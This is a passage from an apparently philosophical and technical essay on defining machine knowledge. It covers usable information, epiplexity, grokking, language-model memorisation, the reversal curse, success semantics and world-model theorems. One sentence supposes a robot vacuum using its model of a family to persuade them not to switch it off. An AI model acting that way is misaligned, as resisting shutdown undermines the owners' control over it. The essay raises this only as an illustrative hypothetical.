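The two scores for *Y* = 0 add up to *u*₁ + *u*₂ + 2*c*, and so do the two for *Y* = 1, so the reader's average score is the same in both conditions, whatever its weights. Let *m* be *z* when *Y* is 1 and −*z* when *Y* is 0. The average of *m* is then zero. The penalty, log₂(1 + *e*^−*m*), is a curve that bends upwards, so its average is at least its value at *m* = 0, which is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The reader can therefore do no better than predict 50 percent every time, and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

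A single neural network layer can change this. Let *f* now be the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and let the layer compute *h*₁ = *f*(*A* + *B*) and *h*₂ = *f*(*A* + *B* − 1). Then *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ equals *Y* in all four cases. A linear reader given *h*₁ and *h*₂ can get arbitrarily close to 1 bit of information about *Y*, although the layer's only inputs are *A* and *B*.

Xu and colleagues describe such cases as violations of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) denies that the inequality is violated, because the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The second description is better because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, which is a different quantity from usable information.

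Usable information also depends on direction, unlike mutual information. Multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from their product is very hard, so the primes carry far more usable information about the product than the product does about them.

Usable information is also easier to estimate from samples than mutual information, which is hard to estimate when the variables have many dimensions. A researcher trains the best reader of the permitted kind and measures its errors. Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the error of this estimate when the set of permitted readers is not too rich. A probe's performance is in effect an estimate of this kind.

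This gives the vacuum cleaner's model the credit Flint wanted. A reader that can only take weighted sums of pixels will extract almost no information from the video about when the family goes to bed, but it can read the bedtime from a model that lists it. If the reader is a powerful vision system, though, the video might score as well as the model.

Another difficulty is that *V* limits how the reader makes predictions but not how anyone finds the right reader. Suppose *V* contains every program below a certain size. One of those programs will contain the key to an encrypted file, so the file's contents count as usable even if nobody could find that program. The measure also has to be defined for a particular question *Y*, whereas a model of human psychology would help with many.

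### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that does not require choosing a question and that takes the work of learning into account. The paper starts from three paradoxes, each a standard view of information that fits badly with experience in machine learning.

- **A fixed computation cannot add information.** Yet AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started from rules that fit into a few hundred bytes. It ended with a network of tens of millions of parameters that plays better than any human.
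- **The total information in data does not depend on their order.** Yet language models predict English text better from left to right than from right to left.
- **A model trained to predict data can at best match the process that produced them.** Yet someone without time to run the Game of Life step by step has to learn about gliders and other moving shapes, which its rule never mentions.

Finzi and colleagues argue that these views hold only for an observer with unlimited computing power. Their alternative is to ask for the shortest total description that a limited observer could use. Suppose someone wants to send a dataset *X* to a colleague. They can first send a program *P* that assigns probabilities to possible datasets, then use those probabilities to encode the actual one. The program takes |*P*| bits, and the encoded data take log₂ 1/*P*(*X*) bits. Among all programs that run within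 a time limit *t*, let *P*\* be the one that minimises the expected total,

|*P*| + average of log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)

The *epiplexity* of the data is the length of that program, and the *time-bounded entropy* is what remains:

*S*ₜ(*X*) = |*P*\*|

*H*ₜ(*X*) = average of log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*)

Epiplexity is meant to measure the structure that the observer can extract, and time-bounded entropy is meant to measure what looks random to that observer. A sequence of fair coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes it as well as any longer one. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 is low in both. A good random number generator that stretches 128 bits into a million produces data with only 128 bits of ordinary entropy, but for an observer who can't break the generator, the data has nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

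Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks instead. Storing every weight would overstate what a network had learned, so they describe the training process. The simpler of their two estimates is

|*P*| ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/*P*ᵢ(*Z*ᵢ) − log₂ 1/*P*ₘ(*Z*ᵢ))

where *Z*ᵢ is the training example at step *i*, *P*ᵢ the network just before it trains on that example, and *P*ₘ the final network. This is the area under the training loss curve and above the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 8 bits to 3 bits per token over the first million tokens and then stays flat, the area is ½ × 5 × 1,000,000, or 2.5 million bits. (A *token* is a word, part of a word or other small unit of data.) On pure noise the loss never falls, and on trivial data it falls at once, so both give a small area.

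Finzi and colleagues admit that this estimate is not rigorous. In their more careful method, they train a second network on data generated by the first and add up the differences between the two networks' predictions. The simple estimate is typically several times larger, though the two estimates correlate well on the data they tested.

One experiment compared web text, chess games and small greyscale pictures, using 5 billion tokens of each and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Structure made up a tiny fraction of the information in all three. Text had the most structure, followed by chess. The pictures had the least structure despite having the most information in total, because more than 99 percent of it was random detail, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels.

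If household video resembles those pictures, a robot that learns a model and deletes the video loses over 99 percent of the video's bits but keeps the structure it was able to extract. A data recorder keeps everything, including what another system could learn from, but has extracted no structure. This is probably the clearest statement of what Flint found missing from mutual information.

Epiplexity is a property of data relative to a learner, though, so it has to be adapted to apply to a machine. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines an agent's epiplexity as the mutual information between its internal state and the hidden structure of its environment. This brings back the original problem if the recorder's internal state includes its disk. The paper's other definition, which limits computation, avoids this problem.

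Higher epiplexity does not always mean more knowledge either. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the state of a row of cells after 64 steps under a simple rule. Networks that predicted the final row directly learned more structure as their computing budget grew. Other networks worked through the evolution in 16 stages. Above a certain budget, these suddenly did better and their epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the rule. It would be strange to say that a network knows less once it has found the rule. Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its relevance to a given task.

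### A stored table and a learned rule

A network's weights can contain a record of its training data, a rule that generates the data, or a mix of the two. The best-understood example comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 100 + 50 is 37, because the hand returns to zero at 113 and moves on another 37 hours.

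There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and each answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits to specify, so a table of all the answers would take about 87,000 bits. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on only 30 percent of the sums, and a table of those answers would not help with the rest. At first the network behaved as if it had such a table, soon getting every training example right but doing badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

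By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the final network adds. It places each number on a circle, at an angle of 2π*ka*/113 for the number *a*, and does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). It then combines the angles for *a* and *b*, and going round the circle takes care of the wrap at 113. Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score that is approximately a weighted sum of five terms of the form

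cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

For the correct answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113, so every cosine is 1. A single value of *k* would not separate the answers well, because some wrong answer would always score 0.998. With five values, no wrong answer scores that high on all of them.

When Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance, but removing the other 95 percent slightly improved it. These results are unusually strong evidence that a network has learned a rule rather than stored a table of answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how similar circular features arise in a simpler two-layer network.

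The training history complicates the contrast between table and rule. The network first memorised the examples, then gradually built the circular mechanism, and finally lost the memorised part because training favoured small weights. Its accuracy on new sums jumped only during this last stage. For a while before that, the weights already contained a general rule, but someone who tested only the network's answers would have concluded that it had learned nothing general.

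A network's size is no better guide. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small networks on division modulo a prime *p*, using half of the possible problems. They calculated the size of a table of the training answers as

*K* = ½ *p*(*p* − 1) log₂(*p* + 2)

where the 2 allows for two extra symbols in the network's vocabulary. For *p* = 113 this is about 43,000 bits. By training networks on random answers, they estimated that their networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so a network would need roughly 55,000 parameters to hold the table.

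Song and Ye found that many networks larger than this learned the rule straight away instead of memorising first. The outcome seemed to depend on whether memorising or learning the rule was faster. Memorising random answers took about 12 × *e*^(11.1*f*) passes, where *f* is the fraction of the network's capacity that the answers would fill. This gives about 37 passes when *f* is one tenth and about 3,100 when it is one half. Very large networks therefore memorise quickly and find the rule later, while smaller ones may find the rule before they have finished memorising. The point at which the two speeds matched predicted the onset of grokking only roughly, with a consistent offset.

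### Measuring memorisation in language models

Language has no single rule that researchers could look for in the weights. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use compression instead. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in few bits, but this may be because it has stored the text or because it has learned the language. To separate the two, they use a reference model to represent general knowledge of such texts. They measure memorisation by how much shorter the text's encoding becomes when the trained model is available as well as the reference model. For instance, if a model completes the equation for 2¹⁰⁰, the measure should not count the answer as memorised just because the equation was in the training data.

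Morris and colleagues first trained models on random sequences, where there is nothing general to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The models stored more as the dataset grew, until they reached a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

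When trained on real text, the models memorised it until they reached their capacity. As the datasets grew beyond that capacity, the models memorised individual texts less and performed better on new text. Models trained on large datasets could still complete some training passages word for word, but they completed passages they had never seen almost as often. Reciting a passage is therefore weak evidence that a model has stored it.

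Morris and colleagues suggest that a model whose capacity is full has to share information between examples, which forces it to generalise. Song and Ye's results show that this can't be the whole explanation, because their networks often found the rule for modular division while they still had plenty of unused capacity. However, that rule is compact and exact, and most text has no such rule.

### Facts that have no rule

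A system can also know something that it stores in a table and can't derive from a rule. No rule leads from the name "Austria" to the name "Vienna", so people have to learn the capital by heart, and once they have, they know it.

The split between memorisation and generalisation does not match the distinction between knowing and not knowing either. Many documents mention that Vienna is the capital of Austria, so a good reference model predicts it too, and Morris and colleagues' method would count it as generalisation. A street address that appears in only one document would count as memorised. But a model that can supply both on request seems to know both. Epiplexity can include arbitrary facts. If a dataset repeats a fact many times, and the observer has no time to look back through everything it has read, a program that stores the fact once can give the shortest total description.

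However, the usability view does not have to require a rule. On a version without this requirement, a memorised fact differs from a line in a log because the system can find the fact when it is relevant. Whether the fact counts as knowledge then depends partly on how many different questions lead the system to it.

### The reversal curse

Language models do surprisingly badly on one test of this kind, which is whether they can recall a fact in the reverse of the order they were trained on. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne, with 30 paraphrases of each. When the description came before the name in training, the model could give the name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. When the name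 came first, it could give the description from the name 50 percent of the time, but the name from the description 0 percent of the time. In these last trials, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one, so the failure was not just a tendency not to answer.

They found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. It identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knew how often the names had appeared in each order in the training data.

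Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persisted even after training on trillions of tokens. They attributed this to text mentioning a few things very often and most things rarely. To remedy it, they trained on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases in their original word order.

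Swapping the names in a true sentence does not always produce another true sentence. "Paul is Anna's brother" does not imply that Anna is Paul's brother. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines success as answering with the proper inverse relation.

By 2026 researchers had several ways to avoid the reversal curse, but ordinary training still produced it. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, taught models many facts in both directions and then tested them on facts they had seen in only one. Models trained just to predict the next token scored close to zero. Models trained to fill in hidden words scored 100 percent on a simple artificial dataset and 86.4 percent on one about invented celebrities. Ordinary language models trained with an adapted version of this method scored 99.5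 and 45 percent on the same two datasets. If the training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for, the score fell to zero.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined the activations of the successful models. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe found no consistent step from one to the other. They concluded that the models had probably stored two separate entries rather than a single fact that could be read in either direction, though a linear probe might have missed a more complicated connection. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It avoids the curse in ordinary next-token models by adding a form of regularisation to the training data, and finds that even a one-layer network can then learn to reverse facts.

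These 2026 results come from small models (up to 4 billion parameters in Coda-Forno and colleagues' case), so they are evidence about training methods, not about what the largest current systems can answer. They fit the usability view well. Mutual information is symmetric, so it gives no reason to expect the two directions to differ, but usable information can be high in one direction and zero in the other. It seems reasonable to say that GPT-4 knew who Tom Cruise's mother was but did not know who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Similarly, people can understand a foreign word when they read it but be unable to think of it when they need it.

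Berglund and colleagues also found that models could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. The same network could therefore use a fact in both directions from its input but in only one from its weights.

### Whose limits count

The main objection to the usability view is that whether a structure counts as knowledge then depends on who is reading it. Baker and colleagues point out that a claim about usable format always assumes something about the reader's abilities. An encrypted file represents its original contents only for someone with the key. Similarly, a person's brain can recognise objects from the retina's output, so one could say that the retina represents, for that person, which objects are present, but does not do so for an outsider with less computing power.

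The usual choice of a linear reader is also open to question. Baker and colleagues note that it may be too weak, because single neurons can perform nonlinear operations, or too strong, because real neurons connect to only a few others and can't form every weighted sum. If the reader is powerful enough, the data recorder counts as knowing a great deal about the household, and if it is weak enough, nothing counts as knowing anything. Knowledge would then depend on which reader the investigator chose, but Flint wanted it to be a fact about the machine.

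The best reply is that the reader should be the rest of the system. For a layer of a neural network, this means the later layers. For the weights, it means the computation the network runs when someone asks it a question. In the go-kart, the steering can't read the hard drive, so the recordings contain no usable information for the kart. If engineers connected the drive to a computer that could analyse video, the same recordings would become usable, and it seems right that the verdict on the kart should change.

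This reply requires the tester to divide the machine into a structure and its reader, and Flint had hoped to avoid such boundaries. The tester also has to decide how much the reader may adapt. If the later layers keep their actual weights, the test comes close to showing whether the network uses the information. Retraining those layers would show only whether a network of that design could learn to use it. For safety, what the network could learn to use may matter more, since a vacuum cleaner's next software update could give it a better reader.

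Specifying the reader also partly explains error. Suppose an animal's visual system responds slightly differently to horses and to cows on dark nights, but the next stage of processing, the reader, is too simple to tell the two responses apart and treats both as signs of a horse. The information needed to avoid the mistake is present, but the reader cannot use it. Baker and colleagues suggest that such cases can count as misrepresentation. The disjunction problem remains, however, because a limit on computation does not determine what the reader is supposed to pick out.

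The doomed ship is an easier case because its crew could read the position of any headland from their chart in a few seconds. The chart therefore holds information they can use, even though it never guides the ship.

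## Knowledge as what makes action succeed

The crew of the doomed ship could read their chart, but they never acted on it. That matters on another account of knowledge, in which a structure counts as knowledge when it makes a system's actions fit the world. A rat that knows its maze, for example, runs to the cheese instead of wandering about. The account is attractive because a tester could look for knowledge by seeing how the rat's success depends on the maze's layout, without decoding anything inside the rat or choosing a reader for its brain states.

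### Success semantics

The philosopher Frank Ramsey gave an early version of this idea in 1927, using the example of a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested that this behaviour might itself be called a belief that they are poisonous. In 1990 J. T. Whyte extended the idea to every belief. On his account, a belief is true under whatever condition guarantees that the actions it causes will fulfil the desires behind them. Philosophers call this *success semantics*.

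Suppose someone believes a flask contains water. If she is thirsty, the belief leads her to drink from the flask, and if a fire breaks out, it leads her to empty the flask over the flames. Both actions succeed only if the flask contains water, so her belief has that content.

This also offers what seems a reasonable answer to the disjunction problem. Suppose horses, and cows on dark nights, cause the same brain state in a rider. The state leads the rider to fetch a saddle, which goes badly if the animal is a cow, so the state means *horse* and is wrong when a cow causes it. In a lion, a similar state would mean something closer to *large prey*, because either animal would do as a meal.

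One objection is that false beliefs can also lead to success. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, describes a traveller who thinks the four o'clock train leaves at five, but whose watch is an hour fast, so he catches it. Whyte and others reply that *all* the actions a belief might lead to will succeed only if the belief is true. If the traveller told a friend with an accurate watch to come at five, the friend would miss the train.

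The reply works for lucky accidents, but some false beliefs are useful much more widely. A sailor can navigate by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. If he believed this literally, he would still find his way on every voyage, and the belief would fail him only in projects he will never attempt, such as sending a probe to Mars. Under success semantics, his belief is false only if we count actions very remote from anything he does.

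A true belief can also lead to failure if another of the person's beliefs is false. Someone may be right that there are biscuits in the cupboard but wrong about which room the cupboard is in. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, describes the standard answer, which works like solving simultaneous equations. The belief about the biscuits combines with different beliefs in different actions, and its content is the condition it contributes to the success of all those actions.

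Unforeseen obstacles are harder to deal with. An action can fail even when every relevant belief is true, for example because the cupboard is locked. Whyte answered that people who act also believe nothing will get in their way. Nanay replies that this belief can be understood in two ways, and neither helps. If it is whatever a person must believe to be motivated to act, it may be only that the action has some chance of working, and the truth of that belief doesn't guarantee success. If it is whatever would guarantee success when added to the other true beliefs, the theory is true by definition and explains nothing.

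Nanay therefore keeps the theory only for simple states that directly guide movement, such as those that steer a hand towards a cup. This is closer to Ramsey's view, which excluded beliefs that people express in words. González de Prado Salas argues that unforeseen obstacles undermine this version too.

We also need to know what counts as success. Whyte explains beliefs partly through desires and desires partly through beliefs, so he needs some desires that he can identify independently. He proposes, roughly, that a basic desire is for whatever makes the desire go away and reinforces the behaviour that led to that. Someone testing an unfamiliar machine has the same difficulty and usually has to start by choosing a goal and a way to score it.

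### Moving an agent into another environment

Flint takes this approach in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*. He imagines a computer that scans the sky for a satellite and has only enough power to send it one message. At first the computer has a fair chance of success wherever the satellite is. As observations come in, it settles on an estimate of the satellite's position. Just before it transmits, it has a high chance of success if the satellite is at that position and a low chance if the satellite is anywhere else.

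Flint found this counter-intuitive, because people usually think knowledge makes them more flexible. But he argues that the same is true of someone from a community without technology who learns to use a search engine. Her new knowledge lets her cope with far more situations, but it also makes her success depend on the world being a certain way, and she would do worse than before in a world where search engines gave false answers.

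This suggests a test. Let an agent spend some time in one environment, move it suddenly into another, and compare its performance with what it would have achieved if it had been in the second environment from the start. Flint states the comparison in words, but it can be written as

*K* = average over *e*′ of [*S*(*e*′) − *S*(*e* → *e*′)]

where *e* is the original environment, *e*′ is another one like it, *S*(*e*′) is the agent's score in *e*′ if it started there, and *S*(*e* → *e*′) is its score in *e*′ after a sudden move from *e*. The larger *K* is, the more the agent has come to know about *e*.

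Flint applies the test to three go-karts, each about to enter a right turn. One uses a camera to estimate the shape of the turn and plans its steering. Another steers only by bumping into walls. The third is the kart with the data recorder, which steers in the same way. At the last moment, the tester swaps the right turn for a left one. With invented scores out of 100 for three possible left turns, the results might be:

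| Kart | Gentle left | Medium left | Sharp left | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 95, or 70 if moved | 90, or 50 if moved | 85, or 30 if moved | 40 |
| Bumps | 50 either way | 40 either way | 30 either way | 0 |
| Bumps and records | 50 either way | 40 either way | 30 either way | 0 |

The planning kart loses 25, 40 and 55 points, an average of 40, because it has already begun to steer right. The other two lose nothing, since they would have hit the wall anyway. The test therefore shows that the data recorder holds a record and not knowledge, which mutual information could not show.

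The result depends on which environments the tester tries. Suppose all three karts had also learned how their brakes respond. If the brakes worked the same way on every track, moving the karts would never reveal this knowledge. The tester would have to include tracks where the brakes worked differently, and would therefore need some idea in advance of what the karts might have learned.

### Damage and momentum

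A drop in performance after a move may have nothing to do with knowledge. Suppose a pothole before the right turn bends the axle of a kart that only bumps into walls. This kart would have scored 50, 40 and 30 on the left turns if it had started there, but with a bent axle it scores 20, 10 and 0. Its *K* is 30, almost as high as the planner's, though it has learned nothing.

A second comparison would exclude this case. Besides checking that the kart does worse elsewhere, the tester could check that it takes the original turn better after driving the original track than if someone had dropped it there at the last moment. The planner takes the right turn better because it has seen it coming, while the damaged kart takes it worse.

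But momentum can pass both checks. Suppose a kart without a camera picks up speed on a long slope before a steeply banked right turn. The speed carries it round the bank, but would send it into the wall on a flat left turn. Its speed covaries with the slope, helps it on its home track and harms it elsewhere. A thick coat that an animal grows in a cold winter is similar. These might count as knowledge in Demski's broad sense of know-how, which covers even a screw that fits its hole. But Flint wanted to distinguish people building a house from a ball rolling down a hill, and the test is too broad for that.

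### Information that keeps a system going

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a related test that does not require assigning the system a goal. They define *semantic information* as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to keep existing.

They imagine many copies of a system, each in its own environment, and scramble the pairing. If *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of finding the system in state *x* and its environment in state *y*, scrambling replaces it with *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*). The same system states and the same environments occur as often as before, but they no longer have anything to do with each other. The value of the information is then

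Δ*V* = *V*(actual) − *V*(scrambled)

where *V* measures how well the system has kept itself going after some chosen time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the system's entropy. A living bird keeps to a small set of the physical states its matter could be in, while a decaying one spreads over many more.

In their examples, swapping rocks between fields makes them no more likely to crumble within a year, and swapping hurricanes between patches of warm sea leaves them about as strong an hour later. But birds that remember where they have hidden food for the winter will often starve if they are swapped between forests. The rocks and hurricanes therefore have very little semantic information, and the birds have a lot.

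Scrambling deals with damage better than Flint's test does. A kart's bent axle is equally bent before and after the swap, so the effect of the damage cancels out if it does equal harm on every track. Momentum and winter coats still count if they match the surroundings and help the system survive.

The method also separates useful information from the rest. Suppose a system has one bit of information about which of two places contains its food, and another 1,000 bits that make no difference to its survival. The mutual information is 1,001 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert look for the most thorough partial scrambling that leaves survival unaffected, which here removes the 1,000 bits and keeps the one about food. It would also remove the recordings on the go-kart's hard drive.

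They also simulated an agent that starts in the middle of a row of five places and knows exactly which of them contains food. That takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat anything within one step, so it makes no difference whether the food is in place 2, 3 or 4. It only needs to know whether the food is in place 1, in place 5 or in one of the middle three, and these cases have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The entropy of that distribution is about 1.37 bits, which is the agent's semantic information.

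Kolchinsky and Wolpert also suggest that a tester could find the agents in a physical system, without being told where they are, by searching for the boundaries and timescales that give the most semantic information. Flint might welcome this, though Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave it for future work. They acknowledge that the scientist chooses the measure of survival, but argue that staying in existence is a precondition of almost any other goal.

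Most knowledge has little to do with survival, though. Few people would die sooner if they forgot the capital of Austria. A robot vacuum cleaner's model of the family would count as knowledge if the robot used the model to persuade them not to switch the robot off, provided the test ran for long enough, but not if the robot used it only to help a burglar.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's treatment of error is also debatable. They say that a system misrepresents the world when its information harms it. Their example is a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims the other way. On Dretske's account, the bacterium's internal state carries correct information about where the food is, and the error is in its response. On success semantics, a state that makes the bacterium swim left is true only if there is food on the left, so the state is false every time. The bacterium's present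 behaviour doesn't settle which reading is right, which is one reason some philosophers look instead at what its states were selected to do.

### The sunken chart

The doomed ship is the main counterexample to all these tests. Swapping the coastline for another would not make the crew perform worse, because they are not using the chart. If the charts were scrambled among a fleet of such ships, every ship would still sink. Yet Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that the chart was knowledge just because nobody used it later.

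The obvious reply is that knowledge only has to be able to guide action, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The crew would have steered by the chart if they had turned back. If the storm is certain to sink the ship, the tester has to imagine different weather or give the chart to another crew, but these are small changes. It is harder to decide how large a change to allow, because the go-kart's recordings could guide action too if the kart had a computer to analyse them. The chart seems different because the crew can already read it, whereas the kart would need a new ability. So this reply relies on facts about what the reader can do, which the appeal to action was supposed to make unnecessary.

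Charlie Steiner, commenting on Flint's post, gave a more deflationary explanation. He thought people call the chart knowledge before seeing anyone use it because they expect maps to be legible to someone nearby. A tester could try to predict this legibility from the map's atoms alone, but would run into odd cases without also modelling the readers nearby as agents with beliefs and goals. If this is right, whether a chart counts as knowledge depends partly on its surroundings, and an identical sheet of parchment on a lifeless planet would be a doubtful case. Flint's alien artifact was meant to show that the difference is objective, but it was also designed for readers.

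John Wentworth, another commenter, offered a model from economics. Economists usually describe an agent as choosing an action on the basis of its information. Wentworth instead imagines an agent choosing in advance what to do in every possible world, with its lack of information as a constraint. If the agent cannot tell two worlds apart, it has to do the same thing in both:

*a*(*w*) = *a*(*w*′) whenever the agent cannot distinguish *w* from *w*′

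His example is a medieval smith whose iron varies in composition. Suppose there are two kinds of iron and two ways to treat it. A smith who can't tell the kinds apart has only two plans, since he must treat all the iron the same way. If someone hands him a note with a different symbol for each kind, he has four plans, including the one that gives each kind its proper treatment, and he has gained these options even if he never works the iron.

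The model works well for the ship. With the chart, the crew can steer one way if the headland is to the north and another if it is to the south, and they have that choice right up to the storm. The bumping kart gains no choices from its hard drive, because nothing that steers it can respond to the drive. But under the model, the smith gains the extra plans even if the symbols are in a language he has never seen. He can tell the symbols apart, so one of the plans available to him matches each symbol to the right treatment, though he doesn't know which plan it is. The measure of usable information has a similar gap, because it ignores how hard it is to find the right reader.

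Together, the replies suggest that knowledge need not lead to successful action, though it probably has to be available for use in action. The converse, that successful action requires knowledge, is more promising for anyone who wants to test a machine by its behaviour. Flint wanted a definition on which anything that steers the future towards a goal must have accumulated knowledge. Several recent theorems support a version of that claim.

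### What a capable agent must have learned

The idea has a precedent in the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Their result is much weaker than the claim people often cite it to prove, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system. The result is compatible with a controller that responds to every situation in the same way.

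Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove something closer to the popular version. Their agent makes a decision, such as classifying a patient, in an environment where some variables cause others. An experimenter intervenes on the variables, for instance by fixing one at a certain value, either always or with some probability, and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent makes the best decision after every such change, then an outsider who knows how the decisions are scored can almost always work out from those decisions the complete causal structure of the variables that affect the score, and all their probabilities.

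The outsider does this by looking for points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a doctor flags patients as ill, scoring +1 if she is right and −1 if she is wrong, and scoring 0 for anyone she does not flag. She knows that a certain chemical causes a disease in a fraction *q* of the people exposed to it, and the outsider wants to find *q*. He tells her that each patient on a ward has been exposed with probability *m* and is otherwise certainly healthy. Her expected score for flagging a patient is

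*m*(2*q* − 1) − (1 − *m*)

which is zero when *q* = 1/(2*m*). The outsider raises *m* gradually and finds that she starts flagging patients at *m* = 0.625. He can conclude that *q* is 0.8, without asking her and without ever seeing a patient.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider one whose average score falls slightly short of the best possible. The outsider can then recover an approximate causal model, which may miss weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem requires the agent to cope with a very large set of changes. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the environment in ways that affect the score, a restriction that Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan removed in 2025.

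This agent shows its knowledge by doing well after a move, while Flint's planning kart shows its knowledge by doing badly. The two cases are compatible because nobody tells the kart about the move. Its failure shows what it had taken to be true of one particular turn. The doctor's success on a new ward shows that she understands how diseases and treatments work in general.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and that its rules never change. They also assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 −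 *δ* times the best possible chance.

An outsider can use such an agent's behaviour to estimate *P*, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given outcome. The outsider offers the agent a choice of two goals. Both require it to return to the state and take the action *n* times. The first goal is achieved if the outcome occurs at most *r* times, and the second if it occurs more than *r* times. A good agent pursues whichever goal is more likely to be achieved, and its actions show which one it has picked.

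Suppose *P* is 0.7 and *n* is 10. When *r* is 6, the probability that the outcome will occur more than six times is about 0.65, so the best agent bets on "more". When *r* is 7, the probability that it will occur at most seven times is about 0.62, so the agent switches. An outsider who sees the switch at 7 can infer that *P* is between about 0.64 and 0.74. With *n* = 100, the switch comes at 70, narrowing the range to 0.694–0.704.

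For imperfect agents, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate *Q* satisfies

|*Q* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

If *P* is 0.7, and the agent achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.07. An agent that achieves only 10 percent of the best rate, but on goals of up to 10,001 steps, must have *P* right to within about 0.02. But for a rare event, with a *P* of 0.001, the first agent's error could be almost five times *P*, so it might know almost nothing about how likely the event is.

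The result does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can achieve such goals perfectly even though we can infer nothing about the probabilities from its behaviour. This fits the go-karts, since a kart that only reacts to walls does not need a model of the track.

They also tested a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantees about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This result is encouraging because the agents did not meet the method's assumptions, though the environment was tiny.

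The two theorems together imply that coping with a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose two dials on a machine always move together. To reach any goal while the machine stays as it is, an agent only needs to predict what the dials will show next. If an engineer may disconnect one of them, the agent also has to know which dial drives the other.

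Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's *policy*, the rule that takes it from its history and goal to an action, encodes a world model. They do not prove that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan, and they decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows. Their caution is justified, because a machine could satisfy their theorem by looking up its actions in a vast table that lists the right one for every history and goal. An outsider could extract the probabilities from the table, but nothing in the machine would ever compute a probability or be able to report one.

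The competence assumption also limits what we can learn about error from the theorem. An agent that succeeds at nearly everything cannot be far wrong about its environment, so the method recovers the true probabilities. Richens and colleagues point out that the method would recover the agent's own model, right or wrong, if the agent were competent as judged by that model. But then we would have to assume that the agent has a model, rather than conclude it from the theorem.

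### What a capable agent must remember

In both theorems, the agent is told which environment or goal it faces. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that have to work out which environment they are in. Suppose two environments look identical at some junction but require different actions there. An agent with the same memory state in both would act the same way, so it would be wrong in at least one. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must therefore have a different memory state in each, which is Wentworth's constraint again.

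Yamin and colleagues also prove how large the difference has to be. Let *D* be the largest gap between the probabilities that the two environments give to any set of memory states, so that *D* is 0 if memory is no guide to the environment and 1 if it is a perfect guide. Then

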